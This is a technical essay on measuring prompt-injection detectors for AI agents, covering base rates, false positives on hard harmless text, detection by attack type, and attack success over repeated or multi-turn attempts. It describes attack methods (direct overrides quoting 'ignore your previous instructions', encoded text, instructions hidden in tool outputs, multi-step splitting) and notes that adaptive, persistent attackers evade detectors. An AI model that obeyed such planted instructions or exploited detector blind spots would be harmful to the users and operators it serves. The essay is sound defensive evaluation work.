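Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a site's activity logs for break-ins. His example was a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 1 record in 50,000. If a program catches every intrusion, about two-thirds of its alarms are real at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are at 1 in 1,000. A lower detection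 rate reduces this share, the program's precision, much less. If the program catches only 70% of intrusions at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, precision falls from about 67% to 58%.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, because a security officer who keeps checking alarms and finding nothing will learn to ignore them. He was also wary of the low false-alarm rates in an earlier evaluation, because the developers of the tested systems had access to training data very similar to the test data.

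His base rate was an assumption, as he acknowledged, and so is the figure of ten attacks in 100,000 outputs. *PIDS-Bench* calls one attack in a thousand inputs realistic but gives no supporting measurement. The rate can also rise suddenly if someone plants the same attack text on a thousand web pages, and precision would then rise even though the detector hadn't improved. A seller who quotes precision should therefore state the base rate behind it, or give the FPR and let buyers calculate precision from their own base rate.

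When attacks are rare, reporting the share of passed outputs that are safe also makes a detector look better than it is. In the example, the detector misses about one attack among 99,000 unflagged outputs, so a seller could say that 99.999% of what it lets through is safe. The figure would be 99.99% with no detector.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

Users notice false positives when their tasks stop. If a single flag stops a task and the detector errs independently on each output, the probability that it stops a harmless task with n outputs is 1 − (1 − F)^n, the same formula that applies to the windows of a long document. At an FPR (F) of 1% and ten outputs per task, the detector would stop 9.6% of harmless tasks. The company's 100,000 daily outputs would belong to 10,000 tasks, and the detector would wrongly interrupt about 956 of them on a day with ten attacks. Keeping wrongful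 interruptions below 1% of tasks would require an FPR of about 0.1% per output.

Some published defences are much further from that target. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested a three-layer defence for systems that retrieve documents before they answer, using 500 harmless retrieved contexts and models now several generations old. The full defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of the contexts. Ramakrishnan and Balaji consider the trade-off acceptable for most applications, and it may be when the system retrieves one document per question. If each task involved ten retrievals and errors were independent, 44% of harmless tasks would contain at least one false flag.

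False positives are unlikely to be independent. An agent's tool returns the same kind of message each time, so a detector that flags "Password updated." once will flag it whenever a user changes a password. False positives can also cluster by subject. In *PIDS-Bench*, a simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts but 63 of 250 harmless legal ones.

This clustering lowers the share of tasks that the detector stops, because several flags in one task still stop only that task. If the detector flags 1% of outputs and every task has ten, it stops between 1% of tasks (when every output in a stopped task is flagged) and 10% (when each flag falls in a different task). Assuming independent flags gives 9.6%, which is close to the maximum. In Liu's AgentDojo results, where tasks average 3.5 outputs, PIGuard would block about 70% of harmless tasks if its flags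 were independent, but it blocked 59.8%. Unequal task lengths may explain some of that difference.

A detector that blocks a smaller share of tasks can still be worse for users if its errors cluster in one type of task. If they cluster in password changes, for example, people who need to change a password fail every time, even when they retry. A tester who has complete harmless tasks should replay them and count how many of each type the detector would stop, instead of estimating this from the false positive rate per output.

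### Ordinary traffic and hard cases

A test's harmless inputs, called its benign corpus, may be ordinary traffic or hard cases. Ordinary traffic is a representative sample of what the agent reads, and the FPR on it estimates the rate in deployment. Hard cases are harmless texts that look like attacks, such as a security manual that quotes an attack. They expose "over-defence", the tendency to flag suspicious wording whether or not the text tries to instruct the model. The FPR on hard cases doesn't estimate the deployment rate, because the tester has selected text that may be rare in real traffic.

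The best-known set of hard cases is NotInject, from *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the detector now called PIGuard. NotInject's developers looked for words that are much more frequent in injection datasets than elsewhere and filtered out those that don't suggest an attack. They then had language models write harmless sentences using the remaining 113 trigger words. The sentences have three difficulty levels, based on how many trigger words each contains.

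NotInject's difficulty levels help show what a detector is reacting to. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moderation model Granite Guardian flagged 1.77% of the sentences at the easiest level and 10.62% at the hardest. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 sentences. That is a good result, but LLaDA-Guard is designed to find harmful requests and responses, and a NotInject result, like any FPR, needs to be reported with the detection rate on injections at the same threshold.

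*PIDS-Bench* compares two sources of hard cases. The researchers took 872 prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations, selecting them by topics such as security and system prompts rather than because a detector had flagged them. They wrote another 600 themselves in eight families, including attack analysis, guardrail design and harmless role-play. A second annotator labelled 200 of the 1,472 prompts without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases.

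The table compares three detectors trained on the benchmark's own training data with four existing models run as supplied. The F1 column shows results on the ordinary test set, and the other columns show false-positive rates on the hard cases.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, public prompts | FPR, written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (trained for the study) | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
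| DistilBERT (trained for the study) | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies (trained for the study) | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

The DeBERTa-v3 detector has the best F1 and flags only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts, but it flags nearly a third of the security-related ones from public collections. The choice of hard cases also changes the ranking, since ProtectAI v2 does much better than Llama Guard on the public prompts but much worse on the written ones. A reported "FPR on hard negatives" is therefore too vague unless the report names the set.

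Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem for the three trained detectors. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of the hard cases a score of 0.9 or more, well above the borderline. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. For DeBERTa-v3, the lowest flagging rate that met the F1 requirement averaged 22.6% over five training runs.

The detectors probably flag harmless material because they rely on vocabulary and sentence form. The researchers could inspect the workings of only the word-frequency detector, in which "disregard", "system" and "instructions" are among the words that count most towards an attack. It gives a score of 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking. Form also matters, since DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with an explicit instruction-like construction, such as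 "act as a...", and 24.7% of the others. It also flagged 71.9% of the harmless, security-related prompts that the researchers wrapped in JSON to imitate tool outputs.

A developer can train a detector to pass a particular set of hard cases. The researchers added 419 harmless examples in the style of their written prompts to the training data. DeBERTa-v3's false positive rate on the written prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. Testing on the written prompts alone would have suggested that the added examples had nearly eliminated false positives. PIGuard's developers also designed it to reduce over-defence, but it still flagged 29.5% of the clean AgentDojo outputs in Liu's test.

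Used together, the two kinds of corpus can say more about deployment than either can alone. If a share s of harmless traffic resembles the hard cases, the overall FPR is

(1 − s) × (FPR on ordinary traffic) + s × (FPR on hard cases)

DeBERTa-v3 wrongly flags 1.2% of ordinary prompts and 31.4% of the public hard cases. If one in twenty harmless inputs in a deployment concerns security, the overall false positive rate would be about 2.7%, more than twice the ordinary rate. The buyer has to supply this share, which will be high for a security team's research assistant and may be almost zero for a restaurant's booking agent.

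### Which harmless inputs set the threshold

The argument for reporting detection at a fixed low FPR predates these benchmarks. *PromptShield* (2025) tested existing detectors that had reported reasonable results and found that they did poorly when the FPR had to be low. One detector, PromptGuard, caught 22.8% of attacks while blocking 3% of harmless use, a rate that the researchers doubted any model provider would accept. If ten of 100,000 daily outputs were attacks, the detector would raise about two real alarms and 3,000 false ones each day.

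Fixing the FPR makes detectors easier to compare, but "1% FPR" doesn't specify which harmless inputs were used to measure it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* shows how much that choice can matter. It evaluates detectors trained on 694 prompts from three public datasets, testing them on unused prompts from the same datasets and on three outside collections. It also tests LLM Guard, an existing product that uses ProtectAI's v2 detector. Training was repeated on three random splits of the data, and the detection rates below are averages over those splits.

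| Test set | Harmless items | DeBERTa, 1% FPR | DeBERTa, 5% FPR | Word frequencies, 5% FPR | LLM Guard, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 40 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 62.5% | 27.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | 33.7% | 52.2% | 27.8% | 20.6% |
| Injections and NotInject | 339 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 0.3% |
| Qualifire injection benchmark | 1,993 | 9.8% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 33.3% |

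LLM Guard has the highest detection rate in the last row of the table, but it detects almost no attacks when the harmless items come from NotInject, and none at a 1% false positive rate on that set. DeBERTa's detection rate at a 1% false positive rate ranges from 9.8% to 74.4%, depending on the harmless set.

Both the attacks and the harmless items change from row to row, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from each. Some figures are also unstable. On the NotInject set, 1% of the harmless items is about three sentences, and DeBERTa's 35.2% has a standard deviation of 19 points across the three splits. In the first row, 1% is less than half an item, so the 74.4% is the detection rate with no false positives among 40 harmless prompts.

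*PIDS-Bench* offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the attacks the same. Its DistilBERT detector catches 96.3% of them when the threshold allows 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. It catches 78.9% when the threshold limits false positives on the hard harmless prompts, whether the limit is 10% or 5%. The researchers used the correct labels to choose that second threshold, so a real operator would do no better.

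A claim such as "91.4% detection at 1% FPR" needs to include the name of the benign corpus used to measure the false positive rate (FPR). The seller should set the threshold on ordinary traffic, then report how often the detector flags hard benign cases at that same threshold.

### How many harmless items a test needs

A small benign corpus can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector flags none of n harmless items. If its true FPR is p and the items are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

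p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A detector with no false positives in 300 items could still have an FPR of almost 1%, which in the example means a thousand false alarms a day. LLaDA-Guard's clean result on 339 NotInject sentences only rules out rates above about 0.9% for sentences of that kind, and no false positives among 40 prompts leaves open anything up to about 7%.

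Ruling out a false positive rate above 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless items without a single false positive. If one of the 30,000 triggers the detector, the upper limit rises from 3/30,000 to 4.7/30,000, and the test rules out only rates above 0.016%. If one output in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks, a tester would need about 33,000 harmless items without a false positive to support a claim that half of all alarms are real.

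A smaller corpus is enough to measure higher false positive rates. In the constructed example, 50 false positives among 5,000 harmless outputs give a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.3%, which is narrow enough for a buyer to conclude that most alarms will be false. These calculations also assume that the items are independent, so a report should give the raw count of false positives, the number of distinct items, and the number of tools they came from.

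### When no public corpus matches the customer's traffic

A seller may object that these tests measure the wrong thing because no public corpus matches a customer's traffic. A bank's agent reads payment records and a law firm's reads judgments, and neither looks much like a benchmark. The evidence supports the objection. On the security-related prompts in *PIDS-Bench*, DeBERTa-v3's false-positive rate was 37.0% for prompts from one public collection and 4.7% for prompts from another. Text length also matters. *PIShield* (2025) found that several detectors had extremely high false-positive rates on Musique and NarrativeQA, two collections with long texts.

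Even so, a seller who leaves out the FPR for this reason gives the buyer less information. If the seller reports the FPR on a named corpus, a buyer can compare two detectors, or two versions of one detector, on the same material. A high rate on plain business text is a warning whatever the buyer's own traffic looks like. In Liu's tests, the ranking of detectors by FPR was reasonably similar on the two agent benchmarks, although the rates differed.

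The seller can also provide a script that runs the detector, at its shipped threshold, on tool outputs the customer has already logged. The customer doesn't have to label the logs first, because the share of outputs flagged is πT + (1 − π)F, which is almost the same as the FPR when attacks are rare. If one output in 10,000 contains an attack, the flagged share overstates the FPR by at most 0.01 percentage points. That is negligible for a detector with an FPR near 1%. If the FPR is near 0.01%, somebody has to read the flagged outputs to separate attacks from false positives, but there would be only about twenty in a day's 100,000 outputs. A busy customer can also collect more harmless outputs in a day than most published tests contain.

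A customer that has not yet deployed an agent has no logs, so it would have to run a trial without blocking anything. Logs contain personal and confidential data, so the script should run on the customer's own machines, which is impossible if the detector exists only as the seller's online service. The customer also needs to run the script again after adding a tool, because the traffic changes.

The script should count flags for each tool as well as overall. Suppose it flags 1,600 of a day's 100,000 outputs, and 1,300 of those flags fall on the 2,000 outputs of a tool that fetches software documentation. The false positive rate is 1.6% overall, 65% for the documentation tool and 0.3% for everything else. Developers who rely on that tool would find the agent nearly useless, even though most tasks would run undisturbed. The customer could eliminate most of the false alarms by no longer screening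 the tool, but anyone able to edit the documentation could then plant instructions that the detector would not check.

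## Breaking the score down by attack type and attacker effort

The detector in the constructed example missed 172 of 2,000 attacks, and most of the misses were in two of the four attack types. All the attacks arrived in tool outputs. A direct override is an undisguised command, such as "ignore your previous instructions". Encoded text disguises the command with a cipher or an unusual alphabet. A hidden instruction looks like ordinary content, such as a line in a calendar entry that asks for a file to be forwarded. A multi-step attack splits its instruction across several outputs that each look harmless alone.

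| Attack type | Attacks | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 1,200 | 1,188 | 99.0% | 98.3–99.4% |
| Encoded text | 500 | 475 | 95.0% | 92.7–96.6% |
| Instructions hidden in tool outputs | 250 | 150 | 60.0% | 53.8–65.9% |
| Multi-step attacks | 50 | 15 | 30.0% | 19.1–43.8% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,828 | 91.4% | 90.1–92.6% |

Hidden instructions and multi-step attacks make up 15% of the test and 78% of the misses.

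### Three averages from one table

The pooled score of 91.4% counts every attack once, so a type with many attacks in the test has a large influence on it. The unweighted mean of the four rates, (99 + 95 + 60 + 30) / 4, is 71%. A buyer can also weight the rates by the attacks it expects to face:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄

where r is the detection rate for a type and w is that type's expected share of attacks. Suppose a company's agents read invoices and shared documents all day, and the company expects 10% direct overrides, 10% encoded text, 60% hidden instructions and 20% multi-step attacks. The detector would catch 9.9 + 9.5 + 36 + 6 = 61.4% of them. Nearly 39 attacks in a hundred would get through, where the pooled score suggests nine.

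The pooled score weights the four attack categories at 60%, 25%, 12.5% and 2.5%. In a real test, weights like these often reflect which attacks the tester could collect most easily. If the tester added 2,000 more direct overrides and the detector caught 99% of those too, the pooled score would rise to 95.2% even though the detector had not improved. The unweighted mean would not change, but it depends on how the tester divides attacks into categories. Splitting direct overrides into three categories, each with a 99% detection rate, would raise the mean from 71% to 80%.

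The deployment figure is the most useful of the three, but also the least certain. Its margin of error is about ±4.4 percentage points, compared with ±1.2 for the pooled score, because 80% of its weight comes from 300 attacks. A bigger problem is that few buyers know their mix of attacks, and attackers can change it. If attackers learn that the detector misses multi-step attacks, they will use more of them, and the weighted rate will fall towards 30%. A seller should therefore publish the rate for each type so that buyers can apply their own weights, and a buyer should look at the lowest rate as well as the average.

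### Building the table

The tester should write down the categories before running the test. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results could merge the last three rows into "advanced attacks" and report 640 of 800, or 80%, which would hide the 30%.

Categories can describe how an attack is worded, where it appears or what it tries to achieve. The constructed table mixes wording with position, so an encoded command in the notes field of a calendar entry could belong in two rows. The tester needs either a rule for such cases, such as putting each attack in the first row that fits, or separate tables for wording, position and goal. The goal is worth recording, as the BIPIA results in Liu's study showed. With a published list such as PIAtlas, the tester doesn't have to invent categories, but its 34 techniques would leave very few attacks per technique in a small test.

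Every cell should show the number caught and the number tested, because a percentage alone hides how little may lie behind it. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, turns the two counts into a range. For a detection rate p measured on n attacks, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, when the standard error is calculated from the true rate. For 15 of 50 it runs from 19% to 44%.

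The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same interval for 15 of 50, but it fails when the detection rate is near 0% or 100%. If a detector catches 6 of 6 attacks, the textbook interval has zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 100%. Some developers already publish these intervals. *A Bidirectional LLM Firewall*, a developer's report on a guardrail, gives 99.58% to 100% for 912 detections in 912 malicious prompts. All 912 came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the narrow interval applies to requests of that kind and not to planted instructions.

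The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 50 multi-step attacks are ten strategies in five wordings each, the earlier correction for repeated strategies, again with a correlation of 0.3, reduces the effective sample size to about 23 and widens the interval to roughly 15% to 51%.

A tester can label a cell "descriptive" when it contains too few attacks to support a conclusion, for example when its confidence interval is more than 20 points wide. The multi-step row would get that label. It shows that the detector has trouble with such attacks, but if a rival detector caught 40% of the same 50 attacks, that would not prove the rival is better. Narrowing the margin to about five points either way would take about 320 multi-step attacks. In a long table, the tester should also caution readers that, on average, one in twenty 95% intervals will miss the true rate.

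A detector with one threshold has one false-positive rate for the whole table, not one per row, because harmless inputs have no attack type. If a product has separate rules for different attacks, each rule raises its own false alarms. *Evaluation Results*, a developer's report on a detector for coding agents, counts false alarms over 208,127 real sessions. Three rules together flagged six sessions, and the developer lets those rules block. A fourth rule flagged 32,887 sessions (15.8%) and runs in an advisory mode.

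### Agent Threat Rules

Agent Threat Rules is an open collection of detection rules for agents, most of them text patterns that match known attack phrases. It publishes a separate result for each collection of test attacks. The table compares the results of 23 May 2026 with those of 16 June. Socket's *agent-threat-rules* reproduces the May results from the project's documentation. NVIDIA's garak is a tool for probing language models for weaknesses.

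| Attack collection | Attacks | Recall, May | Recall, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks found in the wild | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| garak, all 23 families of probes | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| NeMo Guardrails test examples | 6 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

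The project quotes the first row in public and discloses the difference between the two garak figures in its documentation. The broad set includes types of disguised text that the project chose not to target with its patterns. If the 650 jailbreaks are among the 3,475 probes, the rules catch only about a quarter of the rest. The fall from 98.0% to 97.2% is a difference of five attacks, which the project attributes to removing one rule aimed at one variant of a well-known jailbreak.

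The rules had also been extended to cover garak's probes. Pkg Stats' *agent-threat-rules* preserves an older version of the documentation, in which the entry for release 2.2.0 lists new coverage of those probes next to a garak recall of 97.1%. The 97% therefore shows how well the rules match attacks they were written to catch. The maintainer, Adam Lin, says in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* that every rule had passed its own tests, even where recall on a whole collection was close to zero. The tests for an experimental rule need to include only one attack and one harmless example.

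According to the project, the low scores on AdvBench and HarmBench are expected because those collections contain harmful requests in plain language, and the rules are designed to detect structured attacks. That explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the 99.1% recall on 4,957 attempts by people trying to draw harmful answers from an Anthropic model. Perhaps a rule matches the layout of those transcripts, which an outsider could check by listing which rules fired.

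Every row in the table above also lists a precision of 100.0% and a false-positive rate of 0.0%, because these collections contain only attacks. The false-positive rate is therefore undefined, and the project states under its results that it records the rate as 0. Precision is also undefined on PromptBench and PromptInject, where the rules flagged nothing. The older documentation gave garak's "100%" and "0%" without the note. It also listed 62.7% as the false-positive rate on another collection, PINT, but a second table shows that 62.7% was the recall.

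PINT does contain harmless text. In June the rules caught 63.6% of its attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.25%, or about one false alarm in 400 harmless items. On the project's much larger collection of 65,000 harmless samples, the false-positive rate depends on which "lane" the user selects. The default "hunt" lane runs every rule that the project hasn't withdrawn and flags about 9% of the samples. The "enforce" lane, meant for automatic blocking, runs only the most mature rules with an additional check and flags about 0.24%.

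The false-positive rates in the project's results by collection come from the default lane, so the 97.2% recall presumably belongs with that lane's 9% false-positive rate. Pairing that recall with the strict lane's 0.24% would describe a detector that nobody has tested. The project doesn't give the strict lane's recall and states only that it catches fewer attacks. On the 100,000 daily outputs in the earlier example, the default lane would raise about 9,000 flags and the strict lane about 240.

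### AIProxyGuard

AInvirion's *Benchmarks* covers AIProxyGuard, a filter that sits between an application and its language model. Its main figure is a "Balanced Score" of 75.81%, the average of the detection rate (53.65%) and the share of harmless prompts that the filter lets through (97.97%). The filter catches 74.9% of jailbreaks but only 32.7% of prompt injections. The second rate matters most to someone protecting an agent, and it is probably higher than the rate for injections hidden in content the agent reads. AInvirion reports catching more than 60% of direct injections, so the rate for other injections must be below 32.7%, and it lists attacks embedded in external content as a known gap.

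AInvirion gives the size of each group in the test set, but not the number caught. The sizes (441 jailbreaks, 470 injections and 917 harmless prompts) add up to 1,828, while the stated total is 1,834. No whole number of catches out of 441 rounds to 74.9%, and none out of 470 rounds to 32.7%, so the scored groups must have differed slightly from the published ones. The discrepancy is far too small to explain the 42-point gap between jailbreaks and injections. But with the number caught and missed in each group, AInvirion could have found the discrepancy before publication, and readers could tell whether the filter had failed to process some prompts.

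Attack success rates for models similarly differ between direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect attacks, which come from elsewhere. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, so an average of the two rates would misrepresent both.

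### Twenty tries at a detector

Attacker effort is the table's second dimension, because an attacker who fails once can try again. Effort includes at least the number of attempts, the number of conversational turns in which the attacker can react to the model's answers, and what the attacker knows about the defence.

Misses accumulate over attempts, as false flags do over a task's outputs. If a detector catches a share d of attacks, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts gets past it is 1 − dᵏ. With 95% detection and 20 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Keeping it below 5% over 20 attempts requires a detection rate of about 99.74%. An attack that gets past the detector succeeds only if the agent also obeys it. At the constructed example's attack success rate of 3.4%, the same formula gives a chance of about 50% that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds.

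Real attempts are not independent. A detector with a fixed threshold gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating an attack gives the same result. Similar attacks also tend to fail together. An attacker who sees what was blocked can improve on it, so the tenth attempt may be better than the first. A defender may notice nine failures and lock the attacker out before the tenth. Some of these effects lower the true chance below the formula's result, and others raise it.

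Estimates from the constructed table vary widely depending on how attackers divide their attempts among attack types. With the pooled detection rate of 91.4%, the formula gives an 83% chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets past the detector. If each attacker instead uses only one attack type, the types are as common as in the test, and attempts are independent within a type, the chance is 18% for attackers who use direct overrides, 64% for those who use encoded text, and nearly 100% for the rest. The average across all attackers is 42%. But an attacker who makes five attempts with each type has a 99.99% chance of getting through at least once.

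The drop from 83% to 42% illustrates a general rule. When the chance of success varies between cases but stays the same for every attempt on a given case, the average probability of at least one success can't exceed the figure calculated from the average chance. Repeated attempts then mostly add more successes in cases that were already weak.

### What models show at 1, 15 and 200 attempts

Model developers publish more results broken down by number of attempts than detector developers do. Their figures are attack success rates, not detection rates, but they show how success accumulates over repeated attempts.

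Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark is based on the public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The values in the last column below come from applying the formula for independent attempts to the one-attempt rate.

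| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards. It chose attacks that had worked across several models. The attacks didn't change in response to Opus 5, so the test measures an attacker's persistence but not their ability to adapt.

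As the number of attempts grows, the success rate falls further below what independent attempts would produce. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. More than a third of the attackers in that test would still have failed after a hundred attempts.

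Anthropic's other tests use attackers refined by machine or by professionals. They report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Some runs add the company's prompt-injection probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. All rows below are for models with extended thinking on. The last column shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

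| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding, Opus 5 with probes | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 | 12 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 with probes | 200 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 39 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
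| Browser use, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

In the computer-use test, all of the roughly fifteen successful attacks against Opus 5 came from one of the fourteen scenarios. If a user's work resembled that scenario, each attempt would have a 7.5% chance of success. For work resembling the other thirteen, the success rate would be too low to measure.

In the two Opus 4.8 coding rows, adding the probes cut successful attempts by 70%, but it cut the number of scenarios where the attacker eventually succeeded by only 35%, from 23 to 15. The 70% figure is relevant to an attacker who gets one try per target, and the 35% figure to an attacker who gets 200. The tables don't include the probes' detection rate or false-positive rate, so readers can't tell from them how often the probes would interrupt harmless work.

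The strongest result comes from browser use. With both the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions in place, none of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Because successes cluster by scenario, it is safer to apply the rule of three to the 129 scenarios than to the 1,290 attempts. By that rule, up to about 2% of scenarios like these could still have a weakness.

Percentages based on few scenarios also look more exact than they are. VentureBeat reports that attackers targeting Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the percentages do come from 14 scenarios, their 95% Wilson intervals run from 52% to 92% and from 33% to 79%.

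Anthropic says its refined attackers are stronger than most real attackers, who don't know the target deployment and risk being discovered with every attempt. In the coding test, however, the company tested Opus 5 with an attacker trained against earlier models, so one trained directly against Opus 5 might have done better.

### One message or a conversation

Attackers can also put in more effort by using more turns, rephrasing a refused request or approaching it in stages. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies, though several of the models already have successors. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 attacks within 1,456 longer conversations across all the models. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for attacks over several turns.

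| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally resistant to single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeed more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude. Multi-turn attacks on Grok succeed half as often when its reasoning mode is on.

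The fall in attack success against Nova 2 Lite shows that the two columns don't isolate the effect of extra turns. An attacker in a conversation can always open with the single prompt, so extra turns can't in themselves reduce the chance of success. The rate may have fallen because the two sets contain different attacks and because the second column counts individual attacks, about five per conversation. These differences may also have inflated some of the increases. A cleaner test would pursue the same goals with single prompts and with conversations, and count each conversation once.

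The attacks in one conversation are also related, so the real uncertainty is greater than Conley and Chang's margins, which treat each attack as independent. Their breakdown by model and subject had only five attacks in most cells, so they recommend using it to decide what to test next. Even a perfect score on five attacks has a Wilson interval of 57% to 100%.

Their breakdown by strategy is a good reason to give each product its own table. Averaged over all the models, the five conversational strategies have similar success rates, from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. But within each strategy, the rates for the most and least resistant models differ by at least 79 percentage points. An industry-wide claim that role-play is the hardest attack to stop would therefore be little help to someone choosing a model.

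The study measures models without system prompts or filters and contains no detection rates. In most of its attacks the user asks for something harmful, and few resemble an instruction planted in a calendar entry. Cisco uses the findings to argue for protection outside the model, and it sells such protection. Still, the gap between single prompts and conversations raises a question about detectors that score each text separately, because they could pass every message of an attack that is visible only in the whole conversation.

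### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know nothing about the detector, see only whether an attempt worked, see the detector's score, or have a copy of the detector. Anyone can download an open model or a public rule set and test attacks against it in private, where the operator can't see the failures. Limiting attempts against the live service doesn't prevent this, so a test that allows only a few attempts would understate the threat. A detector that runs only as a hosted service reveals less, but a paying customer can still query it.

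*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that attackers who adapted to the defence defeated defences that had scored well on fixed attack lists. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on such lists.

An adaptive attacker can still be weak, so the word "adaptive" alone guarantees little. *Evaluation Results* gives four detection rates for the same detector. It caught 95.65% of 13,597 ready-made garak probes and 97.5% of 118 attacks labelled adaptive. When language models repeatedly revised their attacks, it caught 83.3% of Claude's 30 and 100% of Mistral's 30. Two of the three adaptive sets were therefore caught at a higher rate than the ready-made probes, probably because those attackers were weak or had too few attempts. The Wilson intervals for Claude (66% to 93%) and Mistral (89% to 100%) overlap, so these results don't establish whether Claude was the better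 attacker.

A report that uses the word should therefore state who or what attacked, how many attempts were allowed per target, what the attacker saw after each attempt, and whether the attacker had a copy of the detector. It should give successes per attempt and per target, both after one attempt and after the full budget. For the constructed example, the entry would read "2,000 fixed attacks, one attempt each, no feedback", so the 91.4% detection rate covers only attackers who never try again.

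## Disclosing tuning and discarded runs

A developer who scores a detector ten times and publishes the best result will usually report a figure above the detector's true rate, even if every run was sound. The figure can rise further if the developer also reads the missed attacks after each run and adjusts the detector. Readers can't tell from a claim of "91.4% detection" whether either happened, so the tester has to disclose how they tuned the detector and which runs they left out.

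### What a tester can fit to the test set

| Choice | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The tester tries many thresholds on the test set and keeps the one that best separates these particular attacks from these harmless outputs. |
| Rules | The tester reads the missed attacks and writes a pattern that matches their wording. |
| Prompts | The tester tries several sets of instructions for a judge model and keeps the highest-scoring set. |
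| Model version | The tester scores every saved copy of the model from training and reports the best one. |
| Preprocessing | The tester strips field names or splits long outputs differently until the score rises. |
| Labels | The tester rechecks only the missed attacks and relabels some of them as harmless. |
| Excluded items | The tester drops an attack type that the detector misses, calling it out of scope. |

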